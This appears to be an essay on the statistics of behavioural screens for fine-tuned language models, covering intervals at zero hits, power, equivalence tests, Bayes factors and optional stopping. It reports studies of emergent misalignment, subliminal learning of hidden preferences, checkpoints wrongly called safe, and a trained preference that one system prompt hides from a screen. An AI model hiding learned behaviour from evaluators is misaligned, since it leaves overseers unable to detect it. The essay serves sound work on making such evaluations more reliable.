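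For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same arithmetic to eight published sets of harmful requests. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to exclude a harm rate of 1% if no response is harmful. None is large enough to exclude a rate of one in a thousand. A model with that rate would have a 73% chance of producing no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Finding no harmful responses can't exclude rates up to 0.57% with 520 prompts, or up to 0.14% with 2,100, the size of the largest set. Reporting these limits requires only the number of prompts.

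The Wald interval shows no uncertainty when a test finds no hits. If *p̂* is zero, so is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which makes the standard error zero and the interval run from zero to zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of 60 zeros is also 60 zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), on comparing language models, notes that intervals based on Student's t-distribution, a common adjustment for small samples, also shrink to zero width. A zero-width interval at zero is correct only if the true rate is exactly zero, however many completions were sampled.

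Such intervals appear in papers on fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies what changes inside a model when bad advice makes it broadly misaligned. One table lists the untouched model's misalignment rate as 0.0000, with an interval of [0.0000, 0.0000]. In one of the paper's experiments, that model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at eight standard questions. By the exact method, this result is consistent with misalignment rates of up to 0.75% on those eight questions.

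The limit is much weaker for similar questions that nobody asked. Nadaf recognises that answers to the same prompt are correlated, so he computes his intervals by resampling whole prompts. This is sensible, but it cannot help when every prompt has a score of zero. If each of the eight questions counts as one observation, zero in eight leaves open that up to 31% of similar questions would produce a misaligned answer if each were asked as many times. An intervention during training eliminated misaligned answers on all 83 prompts in his wider set, which lowers the corresponding limit to 3.5%.

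An observed rate of 100% also carries sampling uncertainty. *LatentMD* (2026) tests whether models mark the boundaries of formatted text correctly, and some models failed almost every time. For an observed failure rate of 100%, it gives a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%, which matches the formula's result for 180 failures in 180 prompts.

A limit on hits also applies only to the responses the judge flags. If a judge flags 85% of misaligned responses, as the one in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* did, then a flagged rate of 4.9% could mean that as many as 5.7% of responses are misaligned.

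### How often the screen would miss

An interval gives the true rates that a result does not rule out. Power is the chance, before the test is run, that the screen will pass, and it depends on the true rate.

| True rate | Chance that the screen passes |
|---|---|
| 2% (control) | 3.2% |
| 3% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 35.3% |
| 7.5% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 86.3% |
| 15% | 98.5% |

The screen usually detects the 10% rate the researcher designed it for, but it misses a true rate of 5% almost two-thirds of the time.

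Rates near 5% are common in this field. *Position* (2026), another position paper, argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence. It reports that fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences produced some misaligned answers. The researchers sampled 150 responses to each of eight prompts. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. If those were the true rates, the 60-completion screen would have detected the first effect 47% of the time and the second 29%. A laboratory that relied on this screen could easily have detected only one of the effects and concluded that the datasets differ.

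A researcher can also fix the power, conventionally at 80%, and calculate the lowest rate the screen would detect at least that often, called the minimum detectable rate. In the example it is 9.0%, just under the rate that matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the more general minimum detectable effect as a power calculation in reverse, useful when the number of test items is already settled. The next table shows how the minimum detectable rate changes with the number of completions, if the control rate is exactly 2% and the threshold is the lowest that keeps false positives under 5%.

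| Completions | Hits needed to pass | False-positive rate | Minimum detectable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2.2% | 13.7% |
| 60 | 4 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 120 | 6 | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| 300 | 11 | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 600 | 19 | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Going from 60 completions to 600 reduces the smallest detectable excess over the control rate from 7.0 points to 1.7. Power does not rise steadily with sample size, because the threshold has to be a whole number of hits. With 200 completions, the threshold is 8 hits, and a model with a true rate of 5% reaches it 79% of the time. With 205, a threshold of 8 would let through too many false positives, so the researcher needs 9 hits and the power falls to 70%. Anyone choosing a sample size near such a jump should calculate the power for that exact number.

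Sampling each prompt more often also makes a screen less likely to miss a real effect, but differences between prompts limit the gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an example from Miller in which collecting more responses to the same questions reduced the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%.

All these figures assume that the researcher knows the control rate. Usually they have to estimate it, which lowers the test's power. Suppose the researcher also samples 60 completions from the comparison model and uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that at least this many of the combined hits would come from the fine-tuned model by chance. If the comparison model has no hits, the fine-tuned model needs 5 hits to reach significance at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 7 if the comparison model has one hit and to 8 if it has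 two. Averaged over the counts that a 2% control rate produces, the power at a true rate of 10% drops from 86% to 42%. The minimum detectable rate rises from 9% to about 15%.

Part of this loss comes from the test. Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's exact test overly cautious in small samples and recommend computing a Beta posterior for each model and examining the difference. But most of the loss comes from sampling variation, since a comparison model with a true rate of 2% can easily produce two or three hits in 60. The remedy is to sample far more completions from the comparison model than from the fine-tuned one. A laboratory that runs the same prompts on the same base model for every study can build up a large control sample, as long as the judge and settings stay the same.

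Testing for many behaviours at once raises the minimum detectable rate further, because each test must meet a stricter standard. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that language models do not mention in their reasoning. It typically tested 30 to 190 concepts per model and divided the permitted false-positive rate by the number of concepts. Its final stage used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs. The 52 biases it detected changed the models' decisions by 3.4 percentage points on average. The paper also reports the minimum detectable effect for several sample sizes.

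### Power computed from the result

A researcher can't find out whether a failed screen was powerful enough by calculating its power at the observed rate. Hoenig and Heisey showed in 2001 that power at the observed effect is only the p-value in another form. If a screen fails with 3 hits in 60, the observed rate is 5% and the power at 5% is 35%, but that 35% is not evidence that the screen failed because it was too weak.

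For a one-sided test based on the bell curve, the algebra takes one line. If the result lies *z* standard errors above the null hypothesis, the p-value depends only on *z*, and the power at the observed effect is

$$\Phi(z - 1.645)$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. A result exactly on the 5% threshold has *z* = 1.645 and an observed power of 50%. Anything that falls short of the threshold has less. Observed power will therefore look low after every non-significant result, whether the study was large or small and whether or not the effect exists.

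The same pattern holds for the binomial example.

| Hits in 60 | p-value against 2% | Power at the observed rate | Highest rate not excluded (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 33.8% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 35.3% | 12.4% |
| 4 (pass) | 3.2% | 57.3% | 14.6% |

Each count has one p-value and one observed power, so anyone who knows the p-value can look up the observed power. Worse, observed power is misleading about the absence of an effect. A count of zero rules out the widest range of effects, but its observed power is zero, which makes it seem that the screen could not have found anything.

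The calculation remains popular. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two groups of 1,200 responses and found a difference of 12.8 percentage points, nearly six standard errors from zero. It also reports "achieved power" above 0.99, which follows automatically from a result that strong. The same appendix states that, with 200 responses per group, the study had 80% power to detect a standardised difference of 0.28 or more. This figure is more useful because it does not depend on what the responses turned out to be.

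*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) makes a subtler version of the mistake. It tested whether writing assistance from a language model introduces gender bias into student essays, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. The minimum detectable effect for the condition with a neutral model was 0.875 standard deviations, a legitimate figure that depends only on the sample size. The observed effect was 0.220 and not significant. Because the observed effect was smaller than the minimum detectable one, the paper concludes that the result reflects insufficient power rather than absent bias. But a small observed effect is also what one would expect if there were no bias. An approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.39 to +0.83, which includes both zero and a large bias, so the data are consistent with either explanation.

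An observed effect can also be significant when it is below the minimum detectable effect. In the control condition of the same study, the effect was 0.661, the minimum detectable effect was 0.909, and the p-value was 0.045. A result only has to exceed about 70% of the minimum detectable effect to be significant. The other 30% is a margin so that most repetitions of the study would reach significance.

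*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on carrying stored memories from one language model to another, interprets a null result from a pilot more carefully. The pilot found a difference of 0.009 on its main measure, but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper says that the result is at least as consistent with a true effect too small to detect as with no effect, and that the pilot cannot distinguish the two. The reported interval, from −0.014 to 0.033, supports the same reading without a power calculation.

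Power at a rate fixed beforehand carries information that the p-value lacks. A screen with 86% power at a true rate of 10% was a fair test for an effect of that size, whereas one with 20% power would probably have failed whether or not the effect existed. But this power is the same for a screen that failed with no hits and one that failed with three. Once the count is known, the interval makes fuller use of it. The equivalence tests and likelihood ratios that can support a claim of absence also start from the count.

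The observed rate is just as unreliable for planning the next sample. A researcher who plans around the observed 5% will calculate that a new screen needs about 230 completions for 80% power against a control rate of 2%. But the first screen was consistent with true rates from 1% to 14%. If the true rate is 3%, the same power takes about 1,400 completions, and if it is 10%, the original 60 were enough. The sample size can instead be based on the smallest rate that matters, which is fixed because the researcher chose it before seeing any hits.

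## When a failed screen supports absence

Once the researcher has chosen the smallest rate that matters, a failed screen can count as evidence of absence, but only under certain conditions. Altman and Bland (1995) discussed a similar problem in clinical trials in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, because the word suggests that the treatments work equally well, when usually the trial has only failed to show that they differ.

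One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a sample size calculation had suggested 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference that doctors cared about was real. Two identical treatments would also produce a significant result about 5% of the time, so the non-significant result was almost no evidence about whether that difference existed. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

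Such misreadings can be harmful. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, yet an overview of all the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results of individual trials for doctors' long delay in recognising the value of streptokinase, the main drug.

A failed screen shows that a behaviour is absent only if three conditions hold. The screen's prompts must be able to bring the behaviour out, and its scorer must be able to recognise it. The screen must have enough power at the smallest rate that matters, which the trial of 100 patients lacked. And the observed count must be more likely if the behaviour is absent than if it occurs at that rate.

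### Could the screen have detected the behaviour?

A power calculation assumes the first premise, because it starts from the rate at which the scorer records hits. The usual check is a positive control, in which the researcher runs the same prompts, settings and scorer on a model known to have the behaviour. If that model fails too, the screen cannot support any conclusion about absence.

Claims about a training recipe need a similar check on the training settings. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. According to Nief and colleagues, the original study of subliminal learning used rank 8 for its open models and found the effect for only four animals. They found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8 but strongly at rank 64. The earlier failure with eagles therefore applied to one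 setting.

This limits what we can conclude from another recent failure. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found almost no effect in the model Ministral, across animals, actors and politicians, and suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable. Ministral may well be resistant, but they trained every model at rank 8, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a higher rank.

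Their study also shows how fine-tuning can interfere with scoring. They asked models for a favourite animal and used a judge model to check whether each response was a valid answer. For one model, Qwen, about 99% of responses were valid before fine-tuning and after the control fine-tuning, but only about 50% were valid after fine-tuning on data from an animal-loving teacher. The judge put the rest in a category that includes responses revealing the preference in the wrong format, so some of the discarded responses may have shown the preference.

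In a 60-completion screen, a scorer that counts unusable responses as misses would hide part of the effect. If half the responses are unusable and 10% of the usable ones show the preference, the hit rate is 5%, and the chance of passing the screen drops from 86% to 35%. Dropping the unusable responses instead leaves about 30 completions, which also lowers the power. Either way, the researcher should report how many responses were usable for each model and read a sample of those scored as misses.

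### Testing for absence at the rate that matters

Ordinary significance tests check whether the data contradict the hypothesis of no effect, while equivalence tests check whether the data contradict the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as some margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which studies whether shrinking a model damages it, calls these two tasks detection and certification. Under its preregistration, failure to find a difference will not count as equivalence, because a small enough evaluation detects nothing.

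When an effect could go in either direction, the standard method is two one-sided tests. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, illustrates this with an invented study of whether a stag's heart rate differs between walking and rutting. It treats differences under 10 beats a minute as too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of +10 or more, and the other whether they rule out −10 or less. With p-values of 0.003 and 0.01, the data rule out both, so any difference is too small to matter. With 0.003 and 0.437, a large negative difference remains possible and the study is inconclusive.

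A behavioural screen usually needs only one of the two tests, because the question is whether the rate is as high as 10%. For *k* hits in 60, the p-value is the probability of a count that low or lower if the true rate is exactly 10%:

$$P(X \le k \mid p = 0.10) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{60}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{60-i}$$

The probability is 0.2% for no hits, 1.4% for one, 5.3% for two and 13.7% for three. At the 5% level, the screen therefore supports absence only if it finds no hits or one hit, which agrees with the one-sided upper limits in the previous section.

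A conclusion that an effect is absent has to state how large an effect has been ruled out. In their letter *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticised a trial whose researchers had concluded that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections. The trial's confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk, and the researchers had been looking for a 25% reduction. If the 25% figure was also absolute, they could have ruled out a benefit that large, but they could not conclude that the operation had no effect.

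Researchers disagree about whether the margin has to be set in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points for comparing eight models and repeated the tests at 3 and 7 points to see how much the choice mattered. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support and considers it an advantage that the researcher does not choose the number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins but treats them only as limits on the size of an effect, and it considers one of them, ±0.427, too wide to count as a null result.

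Reporting the smallest supported margin is useful because readers can compare it with the size of effect they care about. But it cannot justify the word "absent", since every dataset supports some margin. The smallest rate that matters gives a standard that the data can fail to meet.

### Likelihood ratios

An equivalence test gives a yes or a no, which hides how strongly the count favours one explanation. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed count under one hypothesis by its probability under another. For the control rate of 2% against 10%, it is

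$$\frac{P(k \mid 2\%)}{P(k \mid 10\%)} = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.90}\right)^{60-k}\left(\frac{0.02}{0.10}\right)^{k}$$

Each miss multiplies the ratio by about 1.09 and each hit divides it by 5, so one hit cancels the evidence from about 19 misses.

| Result of the screen | Ratio in favour of 2% over 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 hits | 166 |
| 1 hit | 30 |
| 2 hits | 5.6 |
| 3 hits | 1.03 |
| "Failed", count not reported | 7.0 |

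Halsey cites the statistician Richard Royall, who proposed treating a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. The ratio for no hits is far above 32. Three hits favour neither rate (the inverse ratio, in favour of 10%, is 0.97), but the screen gives the same verdict in both cases.

A failed screen alone favours a true rate of 2% over 10% by about 7 to 1, because a screen fails 96.8% of the time at 2% and 13.7% of the time at 10%. A reader who knows only that the screen failed would overstate the evidence for the 2% rate sevenfold if there were three hits, and understate it about 24-fold if there were none. If the two rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of the 2% rate rises to 88% given only the failure, 99.4% given no hits, and 51% given three. A paper that reports a failed screen should therefore always give the number of hits.

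These ratios are calculated as if the completions were independent. For a claim about prompts of this kind in general, a rough correction based on the effective sample size of about 37 lowers the ratio for no hits from 166 to about 24.

### How the alternative changes the answer

A likelihood ratio compares only the two hypotheses that the researcher supplies, so choosing a more extreme alternative can make the null hypothesis look better. Halsey illustrates this with an invented study of stress hormones in zebra finches, where the observed difference is 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. The data are 1.35 times as likely under no difference as under a true difference of 1, and 11.02 times as likely under no difference as under a true difference of 2.3.

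Often the researcher has no single alternative in mind. A Bayes factor replaces the alternative's single rate with a prior distribution, π(*p*), and averages the probability of the count over it:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{P(k \mid 2\%)}{\int P(k \mid p)\,\pi(p)\,dp}$$

Values above 1 favour the control rate. Lee and Wagenmakers call a value of 3 moderate evidence and 10 strong evidence. The next table gives the result for four alternatives: two single rates and two ranges in which every rate is equally likely.

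| Alternative to the 2% control rate | 0 hits in 60 | 3 hits in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5% | 6.5 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 10% | 166 | 1.03 |
| Any rate from 2% to 20% | 11 | 0.98 |
| Any rate from 0% to 100% | 18 | 5.3 |

A result of zero hits favours the control rate whichever alternative the researcher chooses, although by very different amounts. With three hits, the choice of alternative also determines whether the result favours the control rate. The bottom row counts as moderate evidence of absence, even though three hits do not exclude a rate of 10% and fit a rate of 5% better than the control rate. The null hypothesis does better in that comparison because the prior puts most of its weight on rates above 10%, which nobody expected, and three hits would be very unlikely at most of them.

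A researcher can err in the other direction by using the best-fitting rate as the alternative. Halsey warns that some software does this by default. No hypothesis fits better than the best-fitting one, so this ratio can never favour the null hypothesis, however many clean completions the researcher collects.

For a screen, a sensible alternative hypothesis is the smallest rate that matters, here 10%, which the researcher has already chosen. For any count under 6 in 60, every rate above 10% fits the data worse than 10% does. With no hits, the evidence against any single rate of 10% or more is therefore at least 166 to 1. Researchers who prefer a range of rates should base it on earlier studies of similar models and show how the result changes with other reasonable ranges.

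None of these figures accounts for how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. If similar fine-tunes had nearly always produced the behaviour, so that the prior odds were 20 to 1 in favour of presence at 10%, a single hit would leave the odds at only about 3 to 2 in favour of absence.

### A rule with three verdicts

The tests for presence and absence combine into one rule. The verdict is "present" if the count excludes the control rate. It is "absent at the rate that matters" if the count excludes that rate and the screen has passed a positive control. Otherwise it is "undecided". The table shows how often the 60-completion screen would give each verdict, assuming it passes the positive control.

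| Verdict | Hits in 60 | True rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 or more | 3.2% | 35.3% | 86.3% |
| Absent at the rate that matters | 0 or 1 | 66.2% | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| Undecided | 2 or 3 | 30.6% | 45.6% | 12.4% |

The researcher with three hits gets an "undecided" result. Even when fine-tuning has added nothing, nearly a third of screens end this way, though the share is sensitive to the exact design. If the researcher had planned 61 completions, two or fewer hits would have excluded a 10% rate, and the chance of correctly concluding absence would have risen from 66% to 88%.

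In larger samples, the first two verdicts can both be correct. Six hits in 120 completions exclude true rates of both 2% and 10%. The behaviour is then present but too rare to matter, and the researcher should report both findings. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses equivalence testing because, with over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant.

Sometimes the data only justify a conclusion of "undecided". *IatroBench* (2026) tested whether language models with more safety training hold back more medical information from laypeople than from doctors. The comparison included only five models, so a correlation had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. The observed correlation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85, and an equivalence test could not establish that the correlation was close to zero. The paper correctly concludes that its hypothesis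 has no support, but the results don't support the opposite hypothesis either.

Repeating an underpowered test can change its verdict even if the model is unchanged. *Phantom Gains* ran the same refusal test three times on the same stored models. The refusal rate appeared to change by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points, and only the second result was significant. Under a rule that allowed only "present" and "absent", the conclusion would have depended on which run the researcher did.

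### Checkpoints that were called safe

Schreiber and Goldstein drew a practical conclusion from non-significant results. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two random seeds. They wrote their own prompts because, by their account, the original study of emergent misalignment reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact, but 6% on 48 preregistered ones. A judge scored the 720 completions per model from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model trained on insecure code as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than its counterpart trained on secure code.

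Seven of the 23 pairs of models met this standard. For those seven, Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from last to first, and called the latest one with a p-value of at least 0.05 "safe". On average, these checkpoints had learned 93% of the insecure coding task, and the paper concludes that stopping early eliminates emergent misalignment.

A p-value of 0.05 or more means only that the test did not detect a difference. The size of the difference it could have missed depends on the precision of the comparison, which varied widely. The results for fully trained models show this variation. For each model, the paper gives a difference and a p-value, which together imply an approximate standard error. Suppose the smallest degradation that matters is 1 point, close to the 1.02 points that the paper counts as misalignment in one run of Qwen3-235B.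 The table applies the rule to six runs without a significant degradation.

| Model and seed | Degradation | p-value | Largest degradation not excluded | Verdict at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 100 | 1.34 | 0.205 | 3.1 | Undecided |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | 1.8 | Undecided |
| GPT-OSS-20B, 200 | −0.48 | 0.653 | 1.3 | Undecided |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 200 | 0.35 | 0.299 | 0.9 | Absent |
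| Qwen3-30B-Base, 100 | 0.34 | 0.192 | 0.8 | Absent |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100 | 0.22 | 0.287 | 0.6 | Absent |

The other ten runs without a significant degradation also rule out a degradation of 1 point, bringing the total to 13 out of 16. This is decent evidence for the paper's claim that emergent misalignment is far from universal, although the calculation treats completions as independent. The undecided runs don't provide such evidence. Llama-3.1-70B's degradation of 0.99 points is almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but the first counts as no effect and the second as misalignment because the measurements differed in precision.

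For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard error is about 1.06 points. If it comes from the t-test that the paper describes, one of the two models must have contributed fewer than 50 scores, because 720 scores from each could not produce a standard error that large on a 10-point scale. The paper excluded completions that contained reasoning about code, which may explain the missing scores.

The same problem affects the safe checkpoints. In the run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base that showed misalignment, the final comparison had a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the comparison was equally imprecise at the checkpoint called safe, 36 steps into a 40-step run, a degradation of 1.7 points would still have passed. Under this criterion, a laboratory that scored fewer completions would also find fewer significant differences, and so would declare later checkpoints safe.

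Searching backwards adds to the problem. Suppose that three late checkpoints are all misaligned and the test has 80% power at each. There is a 49% chance that at least one gives a non-significant result, which would end the search at a misaligned checkpoint. It would be better to start with the earliest checkpoint and continue only while each result rules out a degradation large enough to matter.

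Detecting a difference between two models' harm rates is also harder than bounding the rate of one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a set of 520 prompts has a 23% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%, although it is large enough to exclude a 1% rate for a single model.

The paper's appendices answer part of this criticism. One shows that counting misaligned responses instead of averaging scores identifies the same seven cases, and another checks the judge against a second model. Neither gives an interval for the checkpoints called safe or a margin they had to meet. A correction for multiple testing reduces the misaligned cases from seven to six. This correction reduces false alarms but makes missed effects more common, and missed effects matter more for a claim of safety.

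The most relevant appendix tests early-stopped versions of two models under system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. For Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time under three of these prompts. The fully trained model did so 52–53% of the time, and the control, which was trained on secure code, 21–27%. The early-stopped model had passed as safe, but its rates here were much closer to the fully trained model's than to the control's. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that, in this case, early stopping only suppressed the behaviour.

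The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, giving misaligned answers 45% of the time under a system prompt telling it to be evil, compared with 36% after secure training and 74% after full training. The paper calls the first two rates comparable, but with about 240 answers for each, the interval for the 9-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 18 points, so the data don't establish that they are similar. Under prompts that mentioned code, however, the early-stopped model behaved better than the secure one, which is evidence against a hidden effect of the insecure code.

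### A preference that one system prompt hides

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest possible failure on a screen the same size as the running example. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls. Each of these teachers wrote number sequences to train a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model. Each student then wrote the numbers to train the next, for ten generations. The researchers screened each model by asking it 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counting the answers that mentioned owls.

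With Qwen's default system prompt, which the students had also seen in training, the three tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 12, 11 and 15 of 60 answers. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. With an empty system prompt, all three students mentioned owls in 0 of 60 answers.

The zeros are good evidence about what the students do under an empty prompt. For each student, they exclude rates above 4.9% on these 20 questions. For similar questions, Vo and colleagues put the limit at 16.1%, which would not rule out a 10% rate.

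Scoring errors are a smaller worry. Vo and colleagues had a person and a panel of language models check 340 answers, but only 15 came from these three students under the empty prompt. The checkers found no missed owl preferences among those 15, but from that result alone, up to 20.4% of the unflagged answers could still have expressed one. A rate that high is unlikely because it is hard to choose an owl without using the word, and reading the remaining 165 answers would settle the question.

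The screen also passed a positive control. Under the empty prompt, the three teachers mentioned owls in 78%, 75% and 87% of their answers, so the questions and the keyword search worked. But a positive control should have acquired the behaviour in the same way as the model under test, and the teachers had learned the preference from text about owls, while the students had learned it from numbers. First-generation students would have been a better control. They mentioned owls in 100 of 180 answers under the default prompt but in only 2 of 180 under the empty one, so the empty-prompt screen could hardly detect a preference learned from numbers.

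Vo and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. They measured how training had shifted the teachers' activations away from the original model's, and then how far each student's had moved in the same direction. This activation probe was positive on all 20 questions under the empty prompt, at 26–29% of the teachers' level. It was close to zero for a control model trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

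A positive reading alone is weak evidence. A decoy direction, built from two sets of dolphin questions, gave readings about as large as those from a direction meant to separate owls from dolphins. The team therefore added each student's shift in activations to the original model as it generated text. Under the empty prompt, this made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, while shifts from models without the preference had no such effect. The experiment shows that training left a change that can produce the behaviour. It does not show that the change is fully active under the empty prompt, because the team measured the students' shifts under the default prompt.

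The screen therefore supports the claim that the students do not express the preference at a rate of 10% on these questions with an empty system prompt. The broader claim that they have no preference for owls is false, and testing with the default system prompt is enough to show this. The probe would be more useful to someone who did not know which prompt to try, but building it required the teachers, which an outside tester would probably not have.

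## How choosing the sample size after reading responses distorts the result

A researcher whose screen ends at 3 hits in 60 has an undecided result and can easily generate another 60 completions. If they continue because of that count, then analyse all 120 completions as if they had planned 120 from the start, they are practising optional stopping. The term covers any procedure in which the results so far determine whether sampling continues, unless the analysis follows a rule that allows for this.

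Many researchers look at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to doing this. Many colleagues they spoke to thought it had only a trivial influence on false positives. That influence is easy to calculate for a behavioural screen.

### One extension, worked through

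Suppose the researcher passes the model if the first 60 completions contain at least 4 hits. Otherwise they add 60 more, pool the two batches and apply the ordinary threshold for 120, which is 6 hits. Used alone, that threshold has a false-positive rate of 3.4%. But this procedure gives the model two chances to pass. If X₁ and X₂ are the numbers of hits in the two batches, the probability of passing at one point or the other is

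$$P(X_1 \ge 4) + \sum_{k=0}^{3} P(X_1 = k)\,P(X_2 \ge 6-k)$$

The table gives each term for a true rate of 2%, at which every pass is a false positive.

| Hits in the first 60 | Probability | Further hits needed | Chance of getting them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3.2% | None | – | 3.2% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 3 | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 4 | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 36.4% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
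| 0 | 29.8% | 6 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Total | | | | 5.2% |

The whole procedure has a false-positive rate of about 5.2%, although the researcher would probably report the 3.4% that belongs to the last threshold. The true rate is higher because the researcher extends only the screens that fail on the first batch. When the first 60 completions contain 4 or 5 hits by luck, the researcher stops and keeps the result. If they had extended those screens too, 57% of the false positives from the first batch would have ended below 6 hits in 120 completions.

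The increase from 3.2% to 5.2% is modest, but the total is close to the conventional 5% only because the first threshold was stricter than necessary. The 5.2% figure also applies only if the researcher would have stopped after a second failure. A researcher who would have added a third batch after 5 hits in 120 has a higher false-positive rate, even if the second batch passed and the third was never run. Without a written plan, readers can't tell which procedure the researcher was following, and the researcher may not know either.

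### Repeated looks

Statisticians worked on this problem decades ago because doctors who run clinical trials have good reasons to look at their data early. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the chance of a significant result changes when researchers repeat a test as binomial, normal or exponential data accumulate. The chance becomes noticeably high long before the number of tests is very large. A table in Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the chance of at least one significant result when two treatments are equally good, the outcome is normally distributed and the researcher applies a 5% test at equally spaced points. The next table compares his figures with those for a screen that grows in batches of 60, with the ordinary threshold at each look (4, 6, 8, 10 and 11 hits).

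| Looks | Screen with a true rate of 2% | Pocock's figures for normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 11% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 13% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 14% |

Pocock's figure for the false-positive rate is 19% with ten looks and 37% with 100. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives 37.6% for 100 looks at a comparison of two groups of pupils. According to the review, the false-positive rate of naive repeated testing depends on the number and spacing of the looks.

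The screen's false-positive rate rises more slowly because hits come in whole numbers, so each threshold has to be a little stricter than 5%. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a more extreme case, in which an investigator collects matched pairs one at a time. After ten pairs, the false-positive rate is 19.4% for continuous measurements but only 5.5% for binomial ones, because the first few yes-or-no results cannot reach significance. But by 100 pairs, the binomial rate has risen to 22.7%.

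The distortion also appears when the researcher compares the fine-tuned model with a comparison model that is also sampled. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) simulated two streams of yes-or-no results with the same 10% rate and applied Fisher's exact test after every new pair. The false-positive rate climbed quickly as the streams grew towards 1,000 results each.

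With unlimited looks, a false positive becomes certain. The z-score is the distance between the observed result and the null hypothesis, measured in standard errors. If the null hypothesis is true, the z-score has about a 5% chance of lying outside ±1.96 at any sample size chosen in advance. Two looks close together share most of their data, so the second adds little to the risk, which is why even 1,000 equally spaced looks raise Pocock's figure only to 53%. But if the researcher waits for the sample to grow a hundredfold before each new look, the old data make up only 1% of the total. The new data then determine the z-score almost entirely, so each look has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false positive. The probability that *m* such looks produce no false positive is about 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

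No laboratory can keep multiplying its sample by 100, so a false positive is certain only in theory, but ordinary research habits still produce many of them. Simmons and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations of a study with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between them. If the first test was not significant, the simulated researcher added 10 people to each group and tested again. This produced false positives 7.7% of the time. The table shows the false positive rates from further simulations, in which the researcher could continue up to 50 people per group.

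| People added per group between tests | Starting with 10 per group | Starting with 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

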